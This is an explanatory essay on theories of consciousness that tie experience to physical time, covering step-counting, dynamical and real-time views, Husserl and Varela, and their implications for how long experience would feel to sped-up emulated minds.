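# Theories of consciousness that tie experience to physical time, and what they imply for faster minds

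## What does it mean to run a mind faster, and why might physical time matter?

A theory of consciousness tries to explain which systems have experiences and what makes one experience differ from another. Some of these theories also bear on how long an experience lasts for the one who has it, and whether that length would change if the underlying process sped up. The question comes up most often in discussions of whole brain emulation, or uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. Many writers assume that an emulated person on a faster computer would experience more time in every hour. Other theorists tie experience to physical processes with a pace of their own, such as brain rhythms or the chemistry of living cells, and under their theories the assumption can fail.

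"Experience" here means phenomenal consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) defines this, after Thomas Nagel, as there being something it is like to be the system. Standard examples are the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate. Computational functionalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for experience, whatever the substrate, which is the physical thing that runs it, such as neurons or silicon. *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) recounts that Hilary Putnam, who helped to develop functionalism, was inspired by the way one program can run on quite different computers. Nobody has settled exactly what counts as the same computation, and this causes some of the disagreement about speed.

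Clock duration is how long an experience lasts as measured by an outside clock. Felt duration is how long it seems to last to whoever has it, which is different from how long they believe it lasted by the clock. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Mogensen describes someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes, both at the time and afterwards, that it lasted no more than five. Her mistaken belief does not reduce how much she suffers.

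### Counting steps

On the step-count view, the felt duration of a simulated experience depends on its computational steps, however much clock time they take. The usual argument for this view begins with the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A computation on such a machine is a sequence of configurations, each yielding the next. The sequence has an order but no length in seconds, because the model doesn't include how long the machine stays in a configuration or takes to leave it. If experience depends only on the computation, a fast run and a slow run of the same program must give rise to the same experience, because they go through the same sequence. How long an experience seems is part of what it is like, so the two runs must seem equally long.

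Mogensen illustrates this with a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record her neural activity from birth to death, and engineers then replay her life as a simulation, in under an hour on one run and over decades on another. The idea is that every run feels the same from the inside. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also rests its case for subjective time on thought experiments in which all of a mind's functions slow down or speed up together.

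The argument shows only that changing a program's speed doesn't change felt duration. It does not show that twice as many steps feel twice as long. That would be a strange result for raw processor instructions, because an inefficient version of the same brain model might need ten times as many instructions to reach each state, and few people would expect its subject to feel ten times as much time pass. The steps that matter should therefore be steps of the model, each of which moves the simulated brain forward by a fixed amount of brain time.

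Say that the slice is a tenth of a millisecond (the figure is only for illustration). One second of brain life then takes 10,000 steps. A computer that runs the model 1,000 times faster than the brain gets through 10 million steps per clock second and 36 billion in a clock hour. Divide by 10,000, and the hour contains 3.6 million seconds of brain life, which is 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. The size of the slice cancels out. If k is the speedup factor, meaning how many times faster than normal a process runs by an outside clock, the step-count view comes down to

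felt duration = k × clock duration.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) uses the same factor of 1,000. At that speed, one clock second holds about 17 minutes of subjective time, so an upload watching a coffee mug fall through a video camera can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails before the mug lands. At a factor of a million, a subjective year passes every 31 seconds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish this speedup from the ordinary sense that time is flying or dragging. A stimulant drug may make thoughts race, but it probably does little to the speed of basic neural computation, whereas everything in the upload runs faster.

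The step-count view has odd consequences in extreme cases. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, discusses puzzles of this kind, including one that Campero and colleagues repeat. Suppose someone stops a computation halfway through an experience and restarts it a thousand years later. Either the experience lasted the whole thousand years, or the subject felt nothing between the stop and the restart. On the step-count view, the pause should add nothing to what the subject feels, because it contains no steps. Pruss (2020), in *Timeless flow of consciousness*, imagines a more extreme case, a computer made of perfectly rigid, perfectly meshing gears. A single turn of the crank moves all the gears at once, so the computation of a whole life happens simultaneously. Its states have an order of explanation but no order in time. Pruss concludes that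 either computational theories of mind are false or the felt flow of experience requires no real time, though he warns against confusing real time with external time, since a subject's internal time might be just as real.

Nobody could build Pruss's machine, because no actual gear is perfectly rigid, but it shows what the Turing-machine argument commits its defenders to. A functionalist can accept the result. Dynamicists, who think that cognition essentially unfolds in real time, would instead blame the model for leaving time out. Ritchie and Klein offer a position between these in *Computing in the nick of time*. They start from the usual picture of a computation as an abstractly defined series of steps, and argue that in real-time computing the correct timing is part of the task. Someone who agrees with them can keep a form of functionalism while giving up the step-count view.

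### Four test cases

Running a program on a better computer is only one way to speed up a mind. The four cases below separate how fast a process runs from what kind of thing carries it out.

| Case | What it is | Pace by an outside clock | What its physical parts do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated brain | An imagined living brain in which every physical process speeds up | k times normal | Everything that a brain's parts do, only sooner |
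| Fast simulation | A digital computer running a model of a brain | k times faster than the brain | Processors fetch numbers from memory, change them and write them back |
| Slow simulation | The same program | Far slower than the brain | The same as in the fast simulation, over a longer time |
| Neuromorphic copy | A device whose physical parts interact as neurons do | k times faster than the brain | Parts act directly on one another |

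If all four carry out the same computation, the step-count formula applies to all of them, with k below one for the slow simulation. If the brain model runs 1,000 times slower than the brain, the formula gives 3.6 seconds of felt time per clock hour. A theory on which something besides the computation matters can treat the four cases differently.

Shiller (2023) suggests that consciousness may require causal integration as well as the right sequence of states. Neurons release neurotransmitters that directly change the state of their neighbours. In a computer, the numbers that represent neural activity don't directly change one another, but stay in memory until a processor loads, alters and stores them. To show why this might matter, Shiller imagines a machine that scans a frozen brain, works out what state it would have reached next, and builds a new frozen brain in that state from different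 atoms, then repeats the process. Shiller's intuition is that this series of frozen brains would not be conscious, even though it reproduces the states of a conscious brain in order. He considers the constraint plausible but not established, and has mixed feelings about most constraints of this kind.

But if experience does require parts that act on one another directly, a neuromorphic copy might have experience, while a fast simulation of the same network would have none at any speed, and the question of its felt duration would not arise. If instead a moment of experience takes a fixed number of milliseconds, whatever goes on inside it, even the accelerated brain would have no more moments per clock second than an ordinary one. Both results are inferences from simplified theories, but they show how the same value of k can lead to quite different conclusions. Shiller points out in the 2025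 paper that the chips behind current language models often interleave the computations for many different chats, so the steps of one program need not form an unbroken physical process.

### Moments, resolution and felt duration

People who speak of "faster experience" may mean that a mind has more moments of experience per second, that it has finer temporal resolution, or that its experiences feel longer. In ordinary minds, these can occur separately. On the step-count view, a fast simulation with a fast enough camera would gain all three together, which makes them easy to confuse.

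Experience has a rate in moments per second only if it comes in countable units. William James thought that it flows like a river. If he was right, there may be no such rate, and experience can't be measured by counting moments.

Temporal resolution is how close together two events can be before a perceiver experiences them as one. In *Subjective Duration*, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) observes that hearing has much finer temporal resolution than sight, but time does not seem to pass more slowly in what people hear than in what they see. Closing one's eyes also doesn't make time seem to speed up, although it cuts off a great deal of information.

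In the best-known experiment on this point, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007, *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*) dropped volunteers 31 metres into a net while a hand-held device tested the speed of their vision. The volunteers later estimated that their own fall had lasted 36% longer than other people's falls, but the temporal resolution of their vision had not improved. Stetson and colleagues concluded that subjective time is not a single thing that speeds up or slows down. The result is good evidence that estimated duration can increase without a gain in temporal resolution. It is weaker evidence about how long the fall felt as it happened, because the volunteers gave their estimates afterwards and may have remembered the fall as longer than it had felt.

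### What felt duration might consist in

On one account, felt duration is a number of frames. Mogensen traces the idea to the nineteenth-century naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer and finds its clearest modern defence in the work of the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme. She proposes that experience comes in separate frames, each of which presents one specious present, the short stretch of time that seems to be happening now. Each frame feels like one unit of time, and an event feels as long as the number of frames that make up the perception of it. If a frame took 100 milliseconds, a three-second event would fill 30 of them. If a frame took 50 milliseconds, the same event would fill 60, so it should feel twice as long. Merino-Rajme thinks that people form a rough impression of the count. Since nobody ordinarily notices frames going by, Mogensen suggests that the theory could drop this claim and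 hold that the number itself determines how long an event feels.

On the other account, people judge the duration of outside events by comparing them with the amount of thinking that goes on alongside them. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, argues that people perceive durations only relatively, and that a constant stream of conscious mental activity, separate from perception, gives them something to compare events with. Valtteri Arstila holds a similar view, but while Phillips thinks people are directly aware of their own thoughts, Arstila thinks they notice how quickly they can shift attention, act and react. Both use the idea to explain why time seems to slow down in accidents. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, summarises the claim as saying that the brain works faster through what the senses record, although the senses do not record more. This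 fits the free-fall result, since faster thought need not bring sharper vision. But thought has no obvious unit, so the amounts of thinking in two very different minds may not be comparable, just as we can't say whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

Mogensen thinks that both accounts may be right, one about emergencies and the other about differences in how finely minds perceive time, though he argues that neither makes felt duration matter in itself to welfare. The accounts can give different results for a fast simulation. If the simulated person watches the ordinary world through a camera, they have more frames and more thoughts than usual for each outside event. If they instead live in a virtual world that also runs k times faster, the ratio of thoughts to events returns to normal, but the number of frames per clock second stays k times higher. On the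 thought-based account, nothing would seem slow to that person. Neither Phillips nor Arstila discusses this case, so this is an inference from their account.

Lee doubts that there is anything here to measure, because he argues that experiences have no "phenomenal duration", an intrinsic felt length that is part of what they are like. He imagines a choice between two separate hours of equally intense pain. In one of them, the brain runs twice as fast, which makes the hour subjectively just like two. Almost everyone would choose the other hour, and the natural explanation is that the sped-up hour has a longer phenomenal duration.

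Lee's main reason is his view of how experience is built up in time. When someone hears one sound before another, Lee thinks, the brain first gathers the timing information and then represents both sounds together, in a single experience that has no earlier and later experiences as parts. A stream of consciousness is a series of these atomic experiences. Each one may present events as long or short, but the series as a whole has no felt length. The density of its information does not give it one, because a creature without an internal clock could take in plenty of information and have no sense of duration. That leaves only how long a stretch of experience seems to have lasted when the subject looks back on it.

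Lee accepts the awkward consequence that there is no intrinsic experiential difference between five minutes of constant pain and fifteen minutes of the same pain. The two match moment for moment if each instant of the shorter one is paired with the instant three times as far into the longer one. Philosophers who think that experiences have earlier and later parts, such as Barry Dainton, can resist this, and Lee's paper only sketches the case against them. If Lee is right, the 42 days in the worked example reflect how many states the simulation has gone through and how long the hour would seem to the simulated person in retrospect, not an amount of felt time.

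### Theories that bring physical time back in

Several groups of theorists reject or challenge the step-count view, and they connect physical time to the mind in different ways. Dynamicists hold that a mental process is partly defined by its timing. Some researchers who believe that perception comes in discrete cycles suspect that the alpha rhythm, electrical brain activity at roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second, sets the length of each cycle. According to integrated information theory, experience depends on the causal structure of the substrate, not the program it runs, and that structure has a particular temporal grain, the length of the shortest time unit that counts for the experience. Johnjoe McFadden and other field theorists locate experience in the brain's electromagnetic field, which a conventional computer running a brain model would not reproduce. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff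 link conscious moments to the collapse of quantum states in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Biological theorists such as Anil Seth suspect that experience may need a living body that regulates itself, and the chemistry of such a body has its own speed. Enactivists, as Campero and colleagues describe them, think that experience arises from an organism's close interaction with its environment, which need not speed up when the mind does.

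## Is the timing of a mental process part of what the process is?

The step-count view takes its idea of time from the Turing machine, where time is only the order of the steps. In the 1990s a group of cognitive scientists argued that this is the wrong idea of time for minds. The philosopher Tim van Gelder, their best-known spokesman, called their position the dynamical hypothesis. It holds that people and other animals think by being dynamical systems, in much the same way that the solar system is one, and that digital computers are a poor model for them. The hypothesis is about cognition, which includes perceiving, deciding and coordinating movements, and not about experience. Van Gelder took no stand on whether a digital computer could think. But his hypothesis bears on speed, because if a mental process is partly defined by how long it takes, then a sped-up version is a different process.

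### Time as a quantity

Van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port define a dynamical system as a set of quantities that affect one another and change together "over quantitative time", in the wording of *Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*. Time is quantitative when how much a system changes depends in a regular way on how much time has passed. To work out the temperature of a cooling cup of coffee, for example, you need to know how many minutes it has been standing, not just which moments came before others. The steps of a Turing machine have only an order, and Van Gelder remarks that names from the New York telephone directory would label them just as well as numbers.

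Van Gelder agrees that a laptop, as an electrical device whose voltages change over time, is probably a dynamical system. But he thinks the electrical system and the program are two different systems in the same machine. When a computer simulates a dynamical model of some piece of thinking, it calculates approximate descriptions of the model's behavior, and he doesn't count the computer itself as relevantly similar to the thinker. If he is right, a fast simulation does not go through the brain's dynamics at any speed, but a neuromorphic copy might, because its parts physically act on one another. That conclusion is an inference, since van Gelder left artificial minds aside.

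In one of the best-known dynamical experiments, Scott Kelso asked people to move both index fingers back and forth in time with a metronome. At slow rates they could keep their fingers either in step or exactly out of step. As the metronome sped up, the out-of-step pattern became unstable, and past a certain rate people could only keep their fingers in step. When the metronome slowed down, the out-of-step pattern became possible again only at a rate somewhat below the one at which it had broken down. Kelso explained the switch with one equation for the relative phase of the two fingers (how far one is ahead of the other in its cycle), without any mental instruction to switch. The rate of movement determines which relative phases are stable.

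A change of speed can change what a system does as well as how soon it does it. This seems to count against the idea that a sped-up mind would have the same thoughts, only sooner.

### The same governor, k times faster

To see when speed changes the pattern and when it doesn't, it helps to take van Gelder's favourite example, James Watt's governor for steam engines. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, describes how it works. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms that end in weights. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close the throttle, which slows the engine. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the throttle opens. The engine keeps a nearly constant speed without anything in the device calculating how far to move the valve. In the equation that van Gelder uses, θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, θ′ is how fast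 the angle changes, and θ″ is its acceleration:

θ″ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here ω is the speed of the engine, n the gearing between engine and spindle, g the strength of gravity, l the length of the arms and r the friction at the hinges. Spinning pushes the arms out, gravity pulls them down, and friction damps the motion.

Van Gelder doesn't ask what it would take to build a governor that does exactly the same thing k times faster, but the answer follows from his equation. Whatever angle the original has after kt seconds, the fast version must have after t seconds. Its angle then changes k times as quickly, and its acceleration is k² times as large, so every term on the right has to grow by k² as well. The spinning term does this if the engine turns k times faster, because the speed is squared. In the friction term θ′ has already grown by k, so r must grow by another k.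 The gravity term contains no speed at all, and g/l itself must therefore become k² times larger. Nobody can turn up gravity, so the arms must be k² times shorter. For k = 10, a half-metre arm shrinks to 5 millimetres. For k = 1,000 it shrinks to half a micrometre. (The engine needs rebuilding too, since its own speed must now change k² times as much per second.)

If all this is done, the arms pass through the same angles in the same order, and each stretch of the motion takes the same share of the total time. Only the times at which the arms reach those angles differ. More generally, if the rate at which a system changes depends only on its current state, multiplying every rate by k does not change the system's path through its states.

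But suppose the builder speeds up the engine and leaves the arms unchanged. At a steady speed the arms settle where cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). If they normally sit at about 37 degrees, where the cosine is 0.8, doubling the engine speed lowers the cosine to 0.2. The arms then rise to about 78 degrees and close the throttle much further than they should at the new speed. The governor behaves differently because gravity, which acts on the arms, has not increased to match.

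Kelso's fingers fit the same picture. In the standard version of his model, the relative phase φ changes at the rate

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

and the out-of-step pattern is stable only while b is more than a quarter of a. Moving the fingers faster lowers b relative to a until the pattern gives way. If every process in the person ran k times faster, muscles included, a and b would both be k times larger and their ratio would stay the same. The accelerated person would still lose the pattern, but at a metronome rate k times higher than other people's.

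"Timing" can therefore mean two things. Relative timing is how long one part of a process takes compared with the other parts, and absolute timing is how long each part takes in seconds. The dynamicists' examples show that relative timing matters a good deal. A uniform speedup changes only absolute timing, which affects what a system does only where the system interacts with something that doesn't speed up with it. Gravity is an example for the governor, and the body and the outside world could be examples for a sped-up person.

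### The argument from time

Van Gelder and Port's main argument is that symbolic models of the mind (models patterned on a Turing machine) are essentially incomplete, because cognitive processes always unfold in real time and these models leave real time out. Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, finds two claims in the premise that cognition unfolds in real time. The first is that time is continuous and a thinker is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant. The second is that how long each state lasts and how quickly it gives way to the next matter to the thinker's performance.

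Weiskopf rejects the claim about continuity. Over a fraction of a second, neurotransmitters drift a little further across synapses and muscle fibres contract imperceptibly, but it doesn't follow that the person's cognitive state has changed. Many physical states might correspond to a single cognitive one, and whether they do is what is in dispute. Van Gelder and Port point to tennis, where players must react to continuously changing surroundings. Weiskopf answers that players only need to tell things apart well enough to play, and that much of cognition consists of discarding detail. He adds that neurons turn graded inputs into all-or-nothing spikes before sending them any distance. But an all-or-nothing spike can still arrive at any moment, which weakens this last point, and Campero and colleagues mention smell as a case in which the exact timing of spikes may be critical.

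He accepts the claim about performance, since someone who took a minute to parse every sentence would soon lose track of a conversation. But he doubts that a theory of which mental states an organism is in has to include everything that matters to its success. He draws on Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading symbolic theorist. Each time someone divides 256 by 16 in their head, it takes some amount of time. But the type of event, dividing 256 by 16, has no duration, and Pylyshyn would maintain this even if every possible thinker took equally long to do it. Duration belongs to whatever carries out the process. On this view, the accelerated brain, the fast simulation and the slow simulation could all have exactly the same kinds of thought.

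A symbolic theorist who wants to predict reaction times can add assumptions about how long each basic operation takes. Dynamicists object that these durations can be chosen to fit any data. Weiskopf replies that they can be tested against other tasks that use the same operations, and against facts about neurons. He adds that one of the dynamicists' own leading models of decision-making, Decision Field Theory, has a parameter for the time it takes to weigh one pair of anticipated consequences, and that its inventors also set this parameter by fitting it to the data.

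He suspects that the real disagreement is about multiple realizability, the idea that physically different things can be in the same mental state. If the fine details of timing were part of what a mental state is, two creatures would hardly ever share one. Psychologists might then need different theories for children and adults, because nerve fibres in the frontal cortex keep gaining insulation up to adolescence, which speeds up some kinds of processing. I think this is a good argument against tying mental states to exact numbers of milliseconds.

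It is weaker against the looser idea that a range of speeds is acceptable, wide enough to include children, adults and cats but not a brain running 1,000 times faster than normal.

Eliasmith has a different objection, that van Gelder has set up the wrong opposition. Van Gelder takes "computational" to mean manipulating symbols, but people who model the mind with neural networks also call their models computational. So do Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, the psychologists behind Decision Field Theory and a related model that van Gelder presents as a leading example. Van Gelder offers that related model as an account of high-level decision-making, but it actually describes something like deciding to eat when hungry. The governor also can't do for dynamicists what the Turing machine does for symbolic theorists, because it is a single physical device and doesn't define a precise class of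 systems to which minds might belong. If Eliasmith is right, a brain can be both a dynamical system and a computer, and calling it dynamical doesn't settle whether its speed matters.

### When a late answer is a wrong answer

Ritchie and Klein also think that computation and real time belong together, and they argue for this using an actual digital computer, the Atari 2600 games console, and its version of Pac-Man. The console had no dedicated video memory, so the program had to draw the dots as part of the background. The graphics chip was designed to make the left and right halves of the background mirror images, but players don't eat dots symmetrically. The program therefore had to change the chip's settings while the television's electron beam was crossing the screen, and the beam drew a line every 63.6 microseconds whether the program was ready or not. The best the programmers could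 manage was oblong wafers instead of round dots.

If another program works out the same wafers correctly but finishes too late for the beam, the ordinary view is that it has computed the right answer slowly. Ritchie and Klein say that it has failed at the task, because the task was to have each result ready when the beam needed it. Engineers call computing with such deadlines real-time computing, and they classify the deadlines by what happens when a system misses them. Missing a hard deadline is a total failure. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless, though the system can tolerate a few misses. A result that misses a soft deadline loses value the later it arrives. A program on the Atari could also be too early, so speed alone wasn't enough.

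They consider several arguments for leaving time out of computation. One makes the deadline part of the answer, so that the task becomes the timeless one of producing the pair "output A, time T". They reply that knowing when a result is due doesn't explain how a system reliably delivers it then. Another objection, which they take from Pylyshyn and Weiskopf, is that if timing counts, then cost, size and appearance should count too. But an adding machine can be ugly and expensive and still add correctly, while a real-time system that misses its deadlines gets its task wrong. Timing is also different from computational complexity, which concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. They then turn the dynamicists' argument around, suggesting that if timing is essential to mental processes, the brain may be an embedded computer, one that works inside a larger system and has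 deadlines to meet.

Their reply about cost and looks is convincing. Their reply about "output A, time T" is less convincing, because it concerns what explains a system's success, while a defender of the step-count view is asking what makes two runs the same. In any case, the deadlines come from the things a computer has to work with. If the Atari, the television and the player all ran k times faster, the beam would draw a line every 63.6/k microseconds and the game would go exactly as before. Speeding up the processor alone would spoil the picture. So real-time computing leads to the same result as the governor. A fast simulation that controls a robot in the ordinary world has outside deadlines, but one whose subject lives in a virtual world on the same machine has none, since the program can make each part of the virtual world wait for the others. Ritchie and Klein do not discuss simulated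 people, so this is an inference.

### From cognition to experience

Everything so far concerns what a system does. Someone could accept all of it and still wonder whether timing affects what the system feels. Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to consciousness in digital computers, and timing is one of them. They adapt the levels that the neuroscientist David Marr used to describe information processing: an objection can concern which inputs lead to which outputs (level 1), the algorithm that connects them (level 2), or the physical implementation (level 3). They also grade each objection by force. Degree 1 objections challenge computational functionalism but leave digital consciousness possible, degree 2 objections make it unlikely in practice, and degree 3 objections rule it out. These are some of their verdicts:

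| What experience is supposed to require | Level | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Chaotic coupling of brain, body and world that no digital computer can reproduce | 1 | 3 |
| The right physical timing | 2 | 1 |
| Analogue processing | 2 | 3 |
| The causal structure described by integrated information theory | 3 | 3 |
| Electromagnetic fields of the right kind | 3 | 3 |
| The complexity of biological organisation | 3 | 2 |
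| A living, self-producing organism | 3 | 1 |
| Quantum properties | 3 | 1, or 3 if quantum computing does not count as digital |

Campero and colleagues grade timing as a mild objection because they think it conflicts with the letter of computational functionalism but not its spirit. Textbook definitions of an algorithm leave time out, but a richer notion of computation could include it, and a digital computer could presumably keep the right time. The grade is fair, but the scale measures only whether a digital computer could have experiences at all, and an objection graded as mild can still matter a great deal for speed. If experience needed absolute timing close to the brain's, a simulation might have experiences at k = 1 and none at k = 1,000. If it needed only relative timing, the same simulation could have experiences at either speed.

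Extreme cases test how far one can do without time. Campero and colleagues compare a computer running an algorithm with the same algorithm described on a wall, where the states are still in order but nothing happens. Pruss's rigid gears, which compute a whole mental life in one turn of a crank, are more troubling because they do move and drive one another. The rescaling argument doesn't apply to the gears, because they reach all their states together, whereas the states of a sped-up governor still come one after another however large k becomes. A dynamicist can therefore accept that an accelerated brain has ordinary experiences and deny that the gears have any.

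Pruss's idea of internal time gives the computationalist a reply, if causal order makes up that time and a later gear counts as later for the subject. But in the discussion below his post, Pruss describes a case that counts against this reply. A conscious computer called Alice thinks about calculus for four days, and then an operator backs up her memory. On day 5 she thinks about the foundations of mathematics, and on day 6 about group theory. The operator then restores the backup, and on day 7 she thinks about foundations again. Nothing from day 6 affects the computation on day 7. Yet if foundations made her miserable on day 5, it would be rational for her, at the end of day 6, to dread day 7, so day 7 seems to come next for her. The case isn't decisive, since one could deny that the restored Alice continues the Alice of day 6. But if Pruss is right about it, the order of her experiences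 depends on something besides the causal connections within the computation.

Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, asks more narrowly whether the parts of a single experienced moment have to occur at the same time. He treats a moment as a list of ingredients that must all be true of the system, and he allows it to take up a window of several steps. His proof uses a small example in which a system can be in state a, b or c. Ingredient p is present in a and c, and ingredient q is present in b and c. A system that moves from a to b has had both ingredients within two steps, but it has never been in c, the only state that contains both. So a system can have every ingredient of a moment within the window without ever having them all at once.

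The mathematics is simple and correct, but it doesn't settle which condition experience has to meet. Bennett calls the two options Chord and Arpeggio. On Chord, all the ingredients must be present together at some instant, like the notes of a chord. On Arpeggio, each only has to occur at some point in the window. He also proves that if a moment needs n contributors active at once and the hardware can have only c of them active at a time, with c smaller than n, they are never all active together, however long the window. Under Chord, a strictly sequential computer could not have any experience that needs two or more simultaneous contributors.

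Bennett leans towards Chord. He cites experiments in which conscious perception of a stimulus coincides with brief synchrony between distant brain areas, while local activity is much the same whether or not people see the stimulus. In deep sleep, a magnetic pulse to the brain sets off a strong response that doesn't spread. He grants that such findings don't prove Chord. They may not favour it by much, because coordinated firing over some tens of milliseconds could also satisfy Arpeggio with a short window.

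Bennett's proof measures time with a counter that goes up by one whenever the state of the system changes, not in seconds, so a faster processor makes no difference under Chord. Applied to the four test cases, Chord would allow experience in the accelerated brain and in a neuromorphic copy whose parts work simultaneously, but rule it out in both the fast and the slow simulation if a strictly sequential processor runs them. Arpeggio would make clock speed matter, but only if the window had a fixed length in milliseconds. With a window of 100 milliseconds, a simulation that took a second to go through the ingredients of one moment would not fit, but the same program running 1,000 times faster would. Both results are inferences, and Bennett acknowledges that real chips do many things at once.

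Whether a sequential computer can satisfy Chord also depends on what counts as an ingredient being present. The computer updates its simulated neurons one by one but keeps their values in memory, so the whole state of the simulated brain is there at once at the end of each round. Bennett notes that the gap between his two conditions closes when ingredients persist long enough within the window. A sequential machine can satisfy Chord if stored values count as present, but not if only active contributors do. In the second case, the argument relies on something like Shiller's idea that numbers stored in memory don't act on one another.

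Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, think that two conditions Shiller adds to causal integration are badly motivated. Shiller requires that a system's working parts correspond fairly directly to physical parts and that they persist over time. Dung and Kersten argue that if these are conditions on computing in general, ordinary laptops don't compute, which is absurd. If the conditions apply only to the computations behind consciousness, they look arbitrary, as if what it takes for parts to make up a house depended on whether the parts were wood or concrete. They argue that someone who shares Shiller's intuitions should conclude that computational functionalism is false. Dung and Kersten defend the view that conventional computers can be conscious, using Gualtiero Piccinini's account of a computer as a mechanism whose function is to process states that different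 physical materials can realise. They count the rate and timing of neural spikes among such states, so silicon could reproduce them.

The dilemma also counts against a speed requirement, although Dung and Kersten don't apply it there. A slow laptop still adds, so running at a particular speed can't be a condition on computing in general. Requiring it only for consciousness seems just as arbitrary as the rule about houses, unless there is a reason why experience should have a deadline. Ritchie and Klein show what such a reason could look like, since for some tasks an answer has to come at the right time to be correct. But in their examples something else always sets the deadline, like the electron beam in the television. Anyone who thinks that absolute timing matters to experience has to say what sets the deadline for it.

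## What timescales does human experience have, and what in the brain sets them?

If experience has a deadline, it should show up as a characteristic duration in experience or in the brain activity behind it. Human experience has several candidates. Two flashes less than about a tenth of a second apart look simultaneous. A spoken phrase seems to be happening now although its first word is over. Listeners can follow a story only if they connect what they hear with what they heard half a minute ago. The implications for a faster mind depend on whether these durations are fixed in seconds or only in proportion to one another and to the events the person is following.

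### Husserl's present and Varela's three scales

Edmund Husserl, the philosopher who founded phenomenology (the careful description of experience from the first-person point of view), asked how people can hear a melody. If they were aware only of the current note, they would hear no tune, and if the earlier notes were still sounding for them, they would hear a chord. He answered that every present has three inseparable parts: the current note, "retention" of the notes that have just gone, and "protention", an openness to whatever comes next. Retention differs from ordinary memory because the last note is still part of the present, as just past, while someone who recalls yesterday's concert brings back something that had gone.

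Husserl also distinguished the time of objects and events, the time of the acts in which people perceive them, and an underlying flow of consciousness that includes both. Vargas, Canales-Johnson and Fuentes (2013), in *Neurofenomenología del tiempo según Francisco Varela*, illustrate the second of these with someone who sees an object, closes her eyes, and opens them to find a different object somewhere else. No single object has moved, so there is no movement to measure, but she is still aware that time has passed.

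The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela added lengths in seconds to this analysis, which had none, in *Present-time consciousness* (1999). He called his programme neurophenomenology because descriptions of experience and findings about the brain were supposed to constrain each other. He objected to treating time as a string of separate moments, as he thought both classical physics and the modern theory of computation did. He matched Husserl's three levels to three nested scales of brain activity, which he named 1/10, 1 and 10 after their rough lengths in seconds. The last column is an inference about what would happen to each scale in an accelerated brain.

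| Varela's scale | Husserl's level | What happens at this scale | Length in a brain running 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 second | Objects and events | The brain registers two events as simultaneous or successive | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 1 second | Acts of consciousness | Distant groups of neurons synchronise and then relax, which makes one present moment | 1 millisecond |
| 10 seconds | The flow of consciousness | Moments link up into a story and a continuing self | 10 milliseconds |

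Varela connected the shortest scale with the alpha rhythm, but he considered the middle scale the most important. An act of perceiving needs many specialised groups of neurons, some of them far apart, to work together. Varela thought that they do this by synchronising, which means that their electrical rhythms fall into step, typically in the gamma band at 40 to 60 cycles per second. The synchronised groups form an assembly that lasts about a second, the time the neurons take to synchronise and relax, and then breaks up as another forms. Antoine Lutz, who worked with Varela, suggested that retention might come about because some local groups keep oscillating after an assembly dissolves and the next assembly recruits them.

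Lutz and his colleagues tested part of this with pictures that look like random dots until a three-dimensional figure appears. People pressed a button when they saw the figure and described how ready they had felt. Those who felt prepared showed synchrony over the front of the head before the picture appeared. Widespread synchrony followed about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, compared with 600 in people who felt unprepared. The time a moment takes to form can therefore double depending on a person's state of mind, so it seems unlikely that any exact number of milliseconds is essential to it.

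Varela's second line of evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and perception switches between them. The images stay the same, so any change must be in perception. Diego Cosmelli and his colleagues found that conscious perception of one image rose and fell with a synchronised network across the cortex. Varela had much less evidence for the ten-second scale, and his only suggestion about its neural mechanism was that one-second moments link together.

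The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science* traces a problem with Varela's account of retention through several authors. Varela and van Gelder both thought that a dynamical system retains its past without representing it, because its current state depends on how it got there. Rick Grush replied that every physical system would then have retention. For example, the angle of a Watt governor's arms depends on how fast the engine was turning a moment ago, but nobody thinks the governor has experiences.

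Dan Lloyd went further and thought that the previous state itself has to be available in the present one. He found a model for this in neural networks that copy their internal state and feed the copy back in on the next cycle. He trained one on random beeps, each followed by a "boop" after a fixed delay, until it could predict the boops. Lloyd didn't claim that the network was conscious. The network keeps its state from the last cycle, however long a cycle takes, so his version of retention fits the step-count view quite well.

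Grush objects more generally that one cannot infer the timing of experience from the timing of brain activity without a further argument. Vargas and colleagues add empirical doubts about gamma synchrony, which can be more widespread in anaesthetised animals than in alert ones. In rivalry experiments it can disappear while the person still sees the image, so it may explain how a percept begins but not how it lasts. When they wrote, no one had disrupted synchrony selectively to see whether people's sense of time changed. They also point out that, although Varela wanted to get beyond clock time, an experimenter uses a clock to decide which brain events coincide with which experiences.

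Whether a present could last one millisecond depends on how literally one takes Varela's scales. Husserl's description would fit such a present just as well, since it could still contain retention, now and protention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Husserl did not think one second was special. Varela's one second comes from how quickly human neurons synchronise. Read this way, his theory implies that a brain running k times faster would go through k times as many presents per clock second, each with the normal structure. Varela gave no reason to think that a present must last a second in every possible mind.

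### Measuring a region's own timescale

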